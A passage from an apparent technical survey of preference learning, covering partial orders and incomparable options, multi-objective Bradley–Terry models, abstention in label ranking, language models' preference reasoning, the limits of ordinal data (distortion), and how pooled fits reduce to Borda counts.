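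Some small partial orders need more than two rankings to represent them. Suppose six answers differ only in whether they include a warning, a source and a list of steps. Three answers each have a different one of these features, and the other three each have a different pair. One answer beats another if it has all of the other's features and at least one more.

The warning-only answer is incomparable with the answer that has a source and steps, so some ranking must put the warning-only answer higher. That ranking must also put it above the source-only answer, which loses to the answer with a source and steps. By the same reasoning, some ranking must put the source-only answer above the one with a warning and steps, and therefore above the warning-only answer. A single ranking can't do both. The same conflict arises for every pair of features, so this order needs three criteria. Orders with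 fewer than six options never need more than two.

*Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* (Bianconi, 2025) states that a partial order's dimension is never greater than its width, the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable options. A computer can find the width efficiently, but deciding whether the dimension is at most 3 is NP-complete. Researchers therefore usually choose the number of criteria in advance. Even a correct number doesn't show what the criteria mean, because different sets of rankings can produce the same partial order.

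### A model with an "incomparable" label

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) learn vector scores from judges who can call two options incomparable. The options are trajectories, records of what an agent did at each step of a task. The judge gives each pair one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Earlier work on learning rewards from comparisons usually discarded the incomparable pairs.

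The model takes the vector of utility differences between the two options, δ, and returns a probability for each label. Drago and colleagues require the following of any such model:

- If one option is better on every criterion by a very large, equal amount, a preference for that option is the most likely label.
- If the differences are close to zero on every criterion, "equally good" is the most likely label.
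- If the differences are very large and equal in size but conflict in direction, "incomparable" is the most likely label.

They then proved that no model with two or more criteria can meet these requirements and have a negative log-likelihood that is convex in δ for every label. Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex loss is global. The proof uses pairs with differences (x, −x), where the first option is better by x on one criterion and worse by x on the other.

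1. When x is very large, in either direction, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four labels. Its probability therefore approaches a limit above ¼ at both ends of the line.
2. A convex function that approaches a finite limit at both ends of a line must be constant. If the loss for "incomparable" is convex, this label has the same probability p everywhere on the line, including at x = 0.
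3. At x = 0, "equally good" must be more likely than p, so p is less than ½. Towards the ends it must be less likely than p. Convexity allows this only if its probability falls to zero at both ends.
4. The two preference labels then share the remaining 1 − p at the ends. Neither can exceed p there, so each has a probability of at least 1 − 2p, which is above zero. By the reasoning in step 2, these two probabilities are constant as well.
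5. Since three of the probabilities are constant, the fourth must be too. But "equally good" is above p in the middle and zero at the ends, which is a contradiction.

With two criteria, the difficulty comes from separating "incomparable" from "equally good". If judges had no label for equality, one could apply Davidson's tie model to the sum of the two criteria, rename its tie "incomparable", and meet the remaining requirements with a convex loss. The result matters less for neural reward models, whose loss is already non-convex in the weights even with ordinary Bradley–Terry data.

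### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model

The model that Drago and colleagues propose, called MOBT, gives each label a weight and divides by the total. Let S be the sum of the differences, and let D be their spread around their mean:

$$S = \sum_i \delta_i, \qquad D = \sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2}.$$

The weights are e^(S/2) for the first option, e^(−S/2) for the second, e^α for "equally good" and e^(γD + β) for "incomparable". The parameters α and β set how readily the judge uses the last two labels, and γ sets how sensitive the judge is to conflict. With one criterion and no "incomparable" label, this is Davidson's model. Removing the "equally good" label as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

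The next table applies the model to the carpet answers with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = ½, the values used in the paper's experiment.

| Pair | δ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | (3, 0) | 0.435 | 0.022 | 0.264 | 0.280 |
| A and B | (2, −2) | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.308 | 0.466 |
| A+ and B | (2.5, −2) | 0.133 | 0.080 | 0.281 | 0.507 |
| A and an exact copy | (0, 0) | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 |

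The model passes the small-improvement test because "incomparable" is still the most likely label after A improves. A weakness of the model is that D measures how unequal the differences are, not whether they conflict. A is better than C on thoroughness and equal on brevity, so the differences don't conflict, yet D is 2.12. If γ were 1, "incomparable" would be more likely than a preference for A. To prevent this, γ must be below 0.707 with two criteria and between 0.306 and 0.612 with three. With four or more, no value of γ prevents it while also meeting the original requirements.

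The probabilities depend on δ only through S and D, so comparisons can identify the sum of the criteria but not necessarily the individual criteria, even with unlimited data. Doubling γ while halving the spread leaves the probabilities unchanged, so γ is fixed in advance. With two criteria, the only remaining ambiguity is their order.

With three criteria, infinitely many sets of differences can have the same sum and spread. For example, (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both have a sum of 3 and a spread of √6, so the model gives them the same four probabilities, even though one option dominates the other in the first case and the criteria conflict in the second. This seems a serious limitation for a model meant to find conflicts.

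Some conclusions hold despite the ambiguity. If the model fits the judge exactly, the behaviour that maximizes the unweighted sum of the learned criteria also maximizes the sum of the true ones. With two criteria, maximizing any positively weighted sum of the learned scores leads to behaviour that no alternative dominates under the true scores. With three, this holds exactly only when the weights are close to equal, and approximately for other weights.

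The experiment used a five-by-five grid in which an agent could move for 20 steps. The objectives were to reach a target in the bottom-right corner, to reach the top row and, in some runs, to avoid obstacles. A simulated judge labelled 5,000 pairs of trajectories in each of ten runs. With two objectives, the model recovered the target reward almost exactly and the top-row reward up to a constant shift. With three, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two learned objectives, and the learned top-row objective wrongly rewarded reaching the target.

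These results match the theory, but the test was easy. The labels came from a simulated judge that followed MOBT, and the learner used the judge's true value of γ. The paper has no human labels, no judge that departs from the model and no comparison with a method that discards incomparable pairs. Training could also stop at a local minimum. The paper's error bound for that case includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable labels and doesn't shrink with more data. Drago and colleagues describe a way to find the global minimum when there are two criteria.

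People may not use the labels as intended. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who found that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that people also do this when the options are similarly attractive. A form with one "can't choose" button would therefore record conflicts and near-ties as the same answer. A dataset for MOBT would need separate buttons and clear instructions.

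### Declining to rank a pair

A model can also produce a partial order by abstaining, or leaving a pair unordered when its prediction is uncertain. In label ranking, where the options are a fixed list, the usual method estimates the probability P(i ≻ j) for every pair and ranks i above j only if it exceeds a threshold q ≥ ½.

Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011) explain in *Label Ranking with Abstention* how an earlier method can produce cyclic preferences. The method trained a collection of models and used the share that ranked i above j as the probability that i is preferred to j. Suppose three models give the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of them rank A above B, two thirds rank B above C, and two thirds rank C above A. A threshold of 0.6 therefore keeps all three preferences, which form a cycle.

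The output can violate transitivity even when it has no cycles. If three of five models rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, A, B, the shares are 80% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 60% for A over C. With a threshold of 70%, the method reports the first two relations but not the third, although transitivity requires it. The earlier method raised the threshold until there were no cycles and then added any missing relations. Here it would report A ≻ C with only 60% support, even though the threshold was meant to exclude relations with so little support.

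Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, avoid the repair by taking the probabilities from a model of whole rankings. Every threshold gives a valid partial order exactly when the probabilities meet this condition, which Peter Fishburn had proved earlier:

$$P(i \succ j) > \tfrac12 \text{ and } P(j \succ k) > \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; P(i \succ k) \ge \min\bigl(P(i \succ j),\, P(j \succ k)\bigr).$$

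Plackett–Luce probabilities always satisfy this condition, as do Mallows probabilities with the Kendall distance and most other common distances. If A, B and C have Plackett–Luce scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.731 for A over B, 0.731 for B over C and 0.881 for A over C. A threshold of 0.7 gives the full ranking, 0.8 gives only A ≻ C, and 0.9 gives no relations.

The guarantee restricts which partial orders the model can produce. Thresholding a Plackett–Luce probability is the same as requiring a minimum score gap, so the pattern with A, A+, B and B+ is again impossible. Mallows models are much more restrictive. With the Kendall distance, they can only leave out all pairs of neighbours in the central ranking, then all pairs two places apart, and so on, so they can't put A and B above C while leaving only A and B unordered. The table counts the different shapes of partial order,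 ignoring which option is in which position.

| Options | All partial orders | Plackett–Luce | Mallows (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| 10 | 2,567,284 | 16,796 | 10 |

A model that abstains needs two measures of quality. Correctness is the gamma coefficient between the prediction and the true ranking, computed over only the pairs the model orders. Completeness is the share of all pairs that it orders. Suppose the true ranking is B, A, C and the model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. At a threshold of 0.7, the model orders all three pairs and gets one wrong, so completeness is 1 and correctness is ⅓. At 0.8, it reports only A ≻ C, so correctness rises to 1 and completeness falls to ⅓.

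A useful model abstains mainly on the pairs it would have got wrong. In Cheng and Hüllermeier's experiments, the probabilistic models gave a better trade-off between correctness and completeness than the earlier method. The main gain was a wider range of completeness, because every threshold was usable, but correctness often improved too.

### Why abstention isn't incomparability

Researchers often call a pair "incomparable" when a model abstains because its predicted probability is near ½. But the probability can be near ½ because the model has too little data, because the options are equally good, or because judges disagree. More data would remove only the first cause, so the model would still abstain on two equally good answers after a million comparisons.

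The reverse error is also possible. Suppose judges who find A and B incomparable must pick one, and 90% of them pick B because it is quicker to read. With a threshold of 0.8, the model outputs B ≻ A, and nothing in the output shows that the judges found the pair incomparable.

Xu and colleagues use people's "I can't decide" answers to learn the threshold along with the scores. Their model has the same form as the Rao–Kupper tie model, and its loss is convex in the scores and the threshold together. The non-convexity result doesn't apply because the model doesn't separate incomparability from equality. It treats an undecided answer as meaning the two scores are "too close to judge", so training pulls them together.

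Better questions could separate the causes of indecision. Xu and colleagues describe a website, All Our Ideas, where people who can't decide may add that they like both ideas, like neither, think the two are the same, or don't know enough about one of them. "Don't know enough" marks a pair that the person hasn't really compared, and "the same" marks a tie. Someone facing a real conflict would probably pick "I like both", but so might someone who finds two good ideas about equal.

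### Can language models recognize an open comparison?

Language models now supply many of the preference labels used in training, so it matters whether they can tell when a comparison has no answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B. Some questions could be answered from the stated preferences, such as whether a beats c when a ≻ b and b ≻ c. For others, the only correct response was that the preferences didn't determine an answer.

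Accuracy was much lower on the open questions and close to zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when the model only had to detect that an item was missing from a list. It was largest for comparisons, where the model had to infer that the available preferences didn't determine the answer.

On partial orders, the models made opposite mistakes. Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro often gave a definite answer to an open question, for example by counting how many stated comparisons each item had won, or rejected the input as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call two items incomparable when a chain of preferences connected them. They scored well on open questions and poorly on the others, so a test with only open questions would have made them look much better than they were.

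In another task, the models compared bundles of items when neither bundle was better item by item. All four almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. Their answers seldom included the caveat that this rule was an assumption. The rule amounts to putting all the weight on one criterion, so it produces a confident preference between incomparable bundles.

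Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option helped on some tasks. On partial orders, it made Gemini-2.5-Pro better at identifying open questions but led Claude-4.5-Sonnet to choose that option even when the question had an answer. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The open questions concern missing information, so success on them wouldn't prove that a model can identify two answers whose merits conflict.

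### Several orderings behind one model's choices

When language models must choose, their choices may follow more than one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

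The researchers first tested whether any single score with independent, identically distributed noise could explain the choices. Such a score implies strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The models' choices violated this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every case. The violations remained significant for all models and tasks when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

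Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the mixture picks ordering k with probability π_k and compares the items by that ordering's scores, with some chance α_k of a purely random choice:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(s_{ik} - s_{jk})\right].$$

This often predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight. An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge well.

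| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

The orderings in a mixture are similar to the criteria in a vector score. If every ordering puts i above j, then i dominates j, and pairs on which the orderings disagree are incomparable in the resulting partial order. The mixture still gives a definite answer for those pairs by picking one ordering at random, so two users who ask the same question may get opposite advice.

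Chawla and colleagues suggest that the orderings reflect different systems of value, which the models absorbed from many authors and annotators. The factual tasks cast doubt on this as a general explanation. City populations have one correct order, yet OLMo 3 7B needed almost five orderings to describe its answers, more than for the moral dilemmas. Different kinds of error could produce the same pattern. In 8 of the 28 cases, the mixture reduced to one ordering, even though the earlier test had found that one ordering with simple noise couldn't explain the choices, so something other than a mixture must account for those violations. Chawla and colleagues name correlated noise and comparisons on several dimensions as other possible causes, but test neither.

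## What order alone cannot reveal about utilities

Most of the difficulties so far have come from noise, missing pairs or conflicting criteria. Suppose instead that one evaluator has a definite utility for every answer to every question, and a learner sees the result of every comparison without error. The learner can then rank the answers to each question perfectly, but it may still choose the wrong language model, because models usually differ on many questions at once.

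*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer three questions. One corrects a dangerous medical error, and the other is slightly better on two minor points.

| Question | Model 1's utility minus model 2's | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | +100 | Model 1 |
| Wording | −0.2 | Model 2 |
| Style | −0.2 | Model 2 |
| Total | +99.6 | |

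Model 2 wins two comparisons out of three, but model 1 is far better overall. If the medical difference were 0.3 instead of 100, all three comparisons would come out the same way, but model 2 would be better by 0.1, so the comparisons alone don't determine which model is better overall.

### Two evaluators with identical data

Whitfill and Slocum turned this into an impossibility theorem. They assume that a model's value to the evaluator is the sum, over all questions, of the expected utility of its answers. An algorithm receives any number of comparisons, each between two answers to the same question, and must pick from a set of available models. No such algorithm picks the best available model for every possible evaluator and every set of models. The proof is short:

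1. Let only two models be available. Model 1 is better on one question, model 2 is better on another, and they are the same on the rest.
2. Take two evaluators who agree about which answer is better on every question but weigh the questions differently. The first prefers model 1 overall, and the second prefers model 2.
3. Both evaluators produce the same dataset, so the algorithm picks the same model for both.
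4. One of them therefore gets the worse model.

The theorem depends on the set of models being limited. If one available model gave the best answer to every question, both evaluators would prefer it, and rankings would be enough to find it. Real models have finite capacity, and training usually penalizes moving far from the reference model, so improving the answer to one question may worsen the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run, and the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began. This is weak evidence of a forced trade-off, because the loss on a held-out comparison can also rise when its label is wrong or the model generalizes badly.

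The same problem can arise within one question if the model can't control exactly which answer it gives, as with the help desk's unchecked draft. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes this point about rewards learned from noiseless preferences.

### Measuring the loss

The theorem shows that an algorithm must sometimes choose wrongly, but not how much utility is lost when it does. Distortion measures this loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006 for elections in which voters have numerical utilities but submit only rankings, according to *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019).

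Suppose a model must use the same strategy for two questions. Strategy 1 is better for the first question and strategy 2 for the second, and the two strategies' utilities on each question add up to 1. If a method that sees only these rankings picks strategy 2, the utilities could be 0 for strategy 2 and 1 for strategy 1 on the first question, and almost equal on the second. Strategy 1 would then have a total utility of about 1.5 and strategy 2 about 0.5. If the method picks strategy 1, the utilities could favor strategy 2 by the same amount. The distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best total utility to the total the method achieves, is therefore 3 for either choice. Picking each strategy with equal probability reduces it to 1.5 in expectation.

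*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) applies distortion to post-training, in which developers use feedback to adapt a language model already trained on a large body of text. The paper treats the model as having a fixed set of m strategies and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which question. The model converts each question into an internal representation and picks a strategy, possibly at random, from that representation alone, so it treats two questions with the same representation the same way. The questions correspond to voters in an election and the strategies to candidates, so the result doesn't depend on people disagreeing.

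The theorem covers any starting model and any algorithm that learns from noiseless comparisons, even if the algorithm can request any number of them. If there are far more questions than the model has strategies or ways of telling questions apart, some utility function makes the distortion at least proportional to √m, even when the utilities on every question add up to 1.

The proof is easiest to follow for a model that has 100 strategies and can't tell any questions apart. Divide the questions into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 is best in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2 and so on, and the remaining strategies follow in numerical order. The algorithm sees these rankings and decides how often to use each strategy. At least one of the first ten strategies must get 10% of the use or less. Suppose it is strategy 7. Now choose utilities that fit the rankings but punish this decision:

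- In group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost 0.
- In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01.

Always using strategy 7 would give an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The trained model gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so it falls short by a factor of 5.7. With m strategies and √m groups, the factor is about √m/2.

To extend this to models that can tell some questions apart, Zhao and colleagues assign questions to the groups at random. Any representation the model learns then contains a similar mix of groups. But this also means that the high-stakes questions have nothing in common that the model could detect. Real high-stakes questions often do, since a question about drug doses is easy to recognize. The square root is therefore a limit on what an algorithm can guarantee, not a forecast of how badly preference training will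 go.

### Good everywhere, best nowhere

A more realistic failure involves a strategy that does well on every question but is seldom the best. Zhao and colleagues call such a strategy a compromise candidate. The table follows the pattern of their example, with specific numbers added.

| Question | Direct | Specialist | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
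| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Pairwise wins | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the model must use one strategy for all three questions, the careful one is best. But the direct strategy has the most wins, so it gets the highest score from a Bradley–Terry fit when all pairs are compared equally often. Reducing all three of the careful strategy's utilities to 0.1 would leave every ranking unchanged but make the direct strategy the best choice.

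Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking is a strategy of this kind. A model backtracks when it stops to recheck or revise an earlier step. This helps if the step was wrong and wastes time otherwise, and the model can't reliably predict whether it will help. They examined answers to ten problems by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, and found that the great majority of its backtracking was unnecessary.

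To test whether judges would penalize backtracking, the researchers took 50 questions each from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated ten answers per question. Where possible, the researchers selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as a human annotator, then chose between them, with either standard annotation instructions or a minimal request to say which was better. The table shows how often it chose each type of answer.

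| Backtracking answer used | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | Standard | 41%, 52% | 22%, 78% |
| Longest | Minimal | 30%, 70% | 6%, 94% |
| Shortest | Standard | 44%, 56% | 28%, 72% |
| Shortest | Minimal | 30%, 70% | 22%, 78% |

The annotator preferred direct answers in every row, including those that used the shortest backtracking answer to reduce the difference in length. The preference is clear on MATH but less certain on LiveBench, because not every LiveBench question had a suitable pair. The paper doesn't state the number of pairs, but the LiveBench percentages fit a sample of 27 and no other size up to 50. With 27 pairs, the standard error would be almost 10 points, so the LiveBench results with standard instructions are compatible with no preference.

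Even the MATH result supports only part of the theory. Both answers in every pair were correct, which excludes the cases where backtracking is valuable. When both answers are right, preferring the one without false starts isn't a mistake. Whether judges' choices favor the worse strategy overall depends on how often backtracking corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong. Suppose the direct strategy is right on 60% of questions, and the careful strategy is right on those and another 20%. If judges prefer the direct answer three times in four when both are right, they choose it on 45% of questions and the careful answer on 35%, even though the careful strategy is right more often. If backtracking corrected the answers to 40% of questions instead, judges would choose the careful answer on 55% and the direct answer on 45%. The experiment didn't measure how often backtracking corrects answers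 or train a model on the preferences, so it leaves open whether preference training suppresses a better strategy.

### Does noise reveal how much better?

The main reply to both theorems is that real judges are noisy, and their noise carries information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, a judge who makes Bradley–Terry errors reveals the sizes of utility differences, while a judge who never makes an error reveals only the order of the utilities. The noisy judge picks the better answer more often as the utility gap grows, so the win rate measures the gap. The perfect judge picks the better answer 100% of the time whether the gap is 0.2 or 100.

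If judges of the three questions above followed the Bradley–Terry model, they would prefer model 2 about 55% of the time on each minor question and model 1 almost always on the medical one. If we convert these rates back into utility gaps and add them up, the total correctly favours model 1.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to use this idea with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. The method repeatedly compares new behaviour with one fixed example, converts the win rate into a numerical reward, and passes the reward to the algorithm. It skips the comparison when earlier results determine the reward closely enough. The algorithm needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with true rewards.

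The proof assumes that the function linking utility gaps to win rates is known and never too flat. Flatness matters when the stakes are high. At a gap of 100, a Bradley–Terry judge picks the worse answer about once in 10⁴³ comparisons, so no realistic dataset could distinguish a gap of 100 from one of 50. Choosing between the two models requires much less precision, because model 1 is better whenever the medical gap is above 0.4.

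A bigger problem is that the win rate may not measure how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error in an otherwise identical answer with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would notice both improvements. If judges prefer the better answer 99% of the time in each case, the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same utility gap, 4.6.

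The model can't separate them because it assumes the same noise everywhere. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary between questions:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right),$$

where q(x) is the amount of noise on question x. A gap of 0.46 with noise of 0.1 and a gap of 46 with noise of 10 both give a win rate of 99%. Noise can also differ between pairs of answers to the same question. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice in economics, treats the difficulty of comparing two options as separate from the difference in their utilities.

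This objection only partly applies to Bradley–Terry. If the two faults appear on opposite sides of one comparison, judges will surely prefer accurate advice with a spelling error to dangerous advice without one. Ordinary preference data can contain such pairs, and a reward model trained on them could learn that accuracy matters more than spelling. But judges only compare answers to the same question, so their choices can't show how much a question about medicine matters compared with one about naming a cat.

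### Is it necessary to know the noise model?

Critics also object that nobody observes the noise. *Time will tell* (2018) warns that assumptions about its distribution may determine the utilities researchers infer from choices. Wang and colleagues proved that if the link function is unknown, the best behaviour can be impossible to identify, even with only two candidates for the function.

Their proof uses win rates of 70%, 80% and 90.3%. Suppose these are the rates for A over B, B over C and A over C. The logistic link function gives utility gaps of 0.85 between A and B and 1.39 between B and C, which puts B 62% of the way from C to A. Other link functions fit the same three rates but put B elsewhere. So the right choice between B and a gamble on A or C can depend on the link function.

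The uncertainty is smaller, though, if the noise is symmetric and small errors are more common than large ones. B must then lie between 60% and 66% of the way up, so only gambles with a chance of A in that range would be in doubt.

More comparisons can narrow the range further. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, showed that a learner can find the best model without knowing the link function, provided that the same function applies to every question and the comparisons are varied enough. This works because the gap in utility between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With a rich set of such triples, the only way to relabel the gaps without breaking this rule is to multiply them all by the same constant. Kallus fixes how far the trained model may move from the reference model, so the constant doesn't affect the result.

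So the exact shape of the noise seems to matter less than whether it is the same everywhere, and the spelling and medical examples suggest that it varies.

Zhao and colleagues give another example of how questions can lose their common scale. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, an option's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its utility. They consider a version where it is proportional to the utility itself:

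$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u(x,y_1)}{u(x,y_1)+u(x,y_2)}.$$

Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 now give the same win rate as 0.009 and 0.001. In the usual model of preferences, the data determine the utilities on a question except for a constant added to all of them, which is harmless because every model gains it equally. Here the unknown constant multiplies the utilities, so we can't tell from the data which questions matter. Zhao and colleagues proved that distortion can then grow in proportion to m, even with noisy data.

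All these results assume that the learner knows the win rate for each pair, but most language-model datasets have only one comparison per question, which isn't enough to determine it. A reward model can pool results from similar questions, but this helps only if their gaps and noise are similar too. Khorasani and colleagues proved that one comparison can't identify the noise on a question, so they estimate it from graded answers, again by pooling. They caution that their estimates may partly reflect errors in the language models used to produce them.

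### Adding a few numerical judgments

Another reply is that order isn't enough, but a small amount of cardinal data can make up for most of what is missing. Zhao and colleagues cite a result by Amanatidis and colleagues that a number of numerical judgments per voter proportional to log² m limits distortion to a constant. Here each voter corresponds to a question, so the total also grows with the number of questions.

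The method starts from a full ranking of the strategies on every question and has three steps:

1. Ask for the utility of the top-ranked strategy.
2. Search down the ranking for the last strategy worth at least about half as much, then the last worth at least about a quarter as much, and so on. Checking the middle of the remaining list each time keeps the search short.
3. Treat every strategy between two cut-offs as if it were worth only the lower one, and choose the strategy with the highest total.

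The next table shows how the worst-case distortion grows with m. Only the two rows without numerical judgments require the utilities on each question to add up to 1.

| Numerical judgments per question | Growth of distortion |
|---|---|
| None, one strategy chosen for certain | m² |
| None, strategy chosen at random | about √m |
| 1 | m |
| Proportional to log m | at most √m |
| Proportional to log² m | constant |

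The saving is large only when there are many strategies. With 100 strategies, the search needs up to 43 judgments per question and guarantees at least 1/3.9 of the best possible utility. Asking for the utilities of the top 43 strategies and counting the rest as zero guarantees 1/3.3, which is slightly better. With 1,000 strategies, the search needs up to 91 judgments and guarantees 1/4, while the simpler method guarantees only 1/12 with the same number. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proved that every deterministic method needs at least on the order of log m judgments per question to keep distortion constant. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that this many would be enough.

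Amanatidis and colleagues studied elections with one winner, but their argument also works for a model that sends different questions to different strategies, because the model can always use one strategy for everything. The argument also requires a full ranking of strategies for every question, which is harder to get in practice. A developer could instead collect numerical judgments on a random sample of questions, but if most of the utility depends on a few rare questions, the sample could miss them.

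The distortion stays constant even if the judgments are rough, as long as each is within a fixed factor of the truth. Yes-or-no comparisons such as "is this at least four times as good?" also work, assuming the utilities on each question add up to 1. That assumption puts the questions on a common scale. Without it, the ratios within the medical question and within the style question do not show which of the two matters more.

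In a few cases, comparisons can provide a common scale without numbers. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling judges to declare a tie unless one response is much better. If answers have only two levels of utility, such as right and wrong, every win then represents the same difference, and counting wins gives the correct total. With more than two levels, a win can again represent a small gap or a large one.

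### Comparing gambles

A learner can also infer cardinal utilities from purely ordinal answers if the options are gambles, as when the traveller compared a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Skalse and colleagues proved a version of this for reward learning, in which preferences between gambles over an agent's whole course of behaviour determine the utility of each course, except for the zero point and the unit.

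For language models, the gambles must span different questions. The two evaluators in Whitfill and Slocum's proof agree even about gambles between answers to the same question, because multiplying all the utilities on one question by the same weight doesn't change those preferences. What separates them is a choice such as this:

- Model X is certain to have the better wording.
- Model Y has a 1% chance of correcting the medical error.

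With the utilities in the first table, Y is worth 1 and X is worth 0.2, so the evaluator picks Y, which shows that the medical correction is worth more than 100 times as much as the better wording. If the evaluator picks X when the chance falls to 0.1%, the correction is worth less than 1,000 times as much. Together, these two ordinal answers place the true ratio of 500 between 100 and 1,000. The obstacle in the theorem comes from restricting each comparison to one question, not from using ordinal answers. Whitfill and Slocum also proved that a complete set of preferences between whole models would determine all the utilities up to one common unit and a harmless constant for each question.

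However, people often handle small probabilities badly, and the most important choices here are between a rare, serious error and a common, trivial one. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for an improvement, and left choices between lotteries to future work.

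## Learning one model from people who disagree

The results in the previous section concern a single evaluator, but most preference datasets combine judgments from many people. The standard method fits one set of scores to all the judgments. If 60% of judges prefer thorough carpet advice and 40% prefer brief advice, the Bradley–Terry model treats the split as noise around one shared opinion.

### What a pooled fit computes

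An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options when a randomly chosen person judges each pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if judges compare all pairs equally often, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count. This is because the fit makes each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. When every option faces the same opponents, an option with a higher score has more expected wins, and therefore more observed wins.

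The argument still holds if some options appear more often than others, as long as the two options in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Wins against options that appear often then count for more. The argument fails if some options are compared with weaker options than others are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

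The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B because they want thoroughness, 40% prefer B because they want brevity, and nobody makes errors. With only these two answers, A ranks first. If we add B′, a copy of B with a spelling mistake, B ranks first, because all the judges prefer B to B′ but only 60% prefer A to B′.

| | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by 60% of judges | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
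| Ranking by 40% of judges | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Pooled score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

B now ranks above A because of its easy wins over the misspelled copy, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The judges who want thoroughness could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer B′ to B. If they all did so, the counts would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for B′, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

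### A mild majority and a minority with more at stake

The same paper gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. For the others, learning about the grant could determine whether they can afford to go. The table adds numbers to this example.

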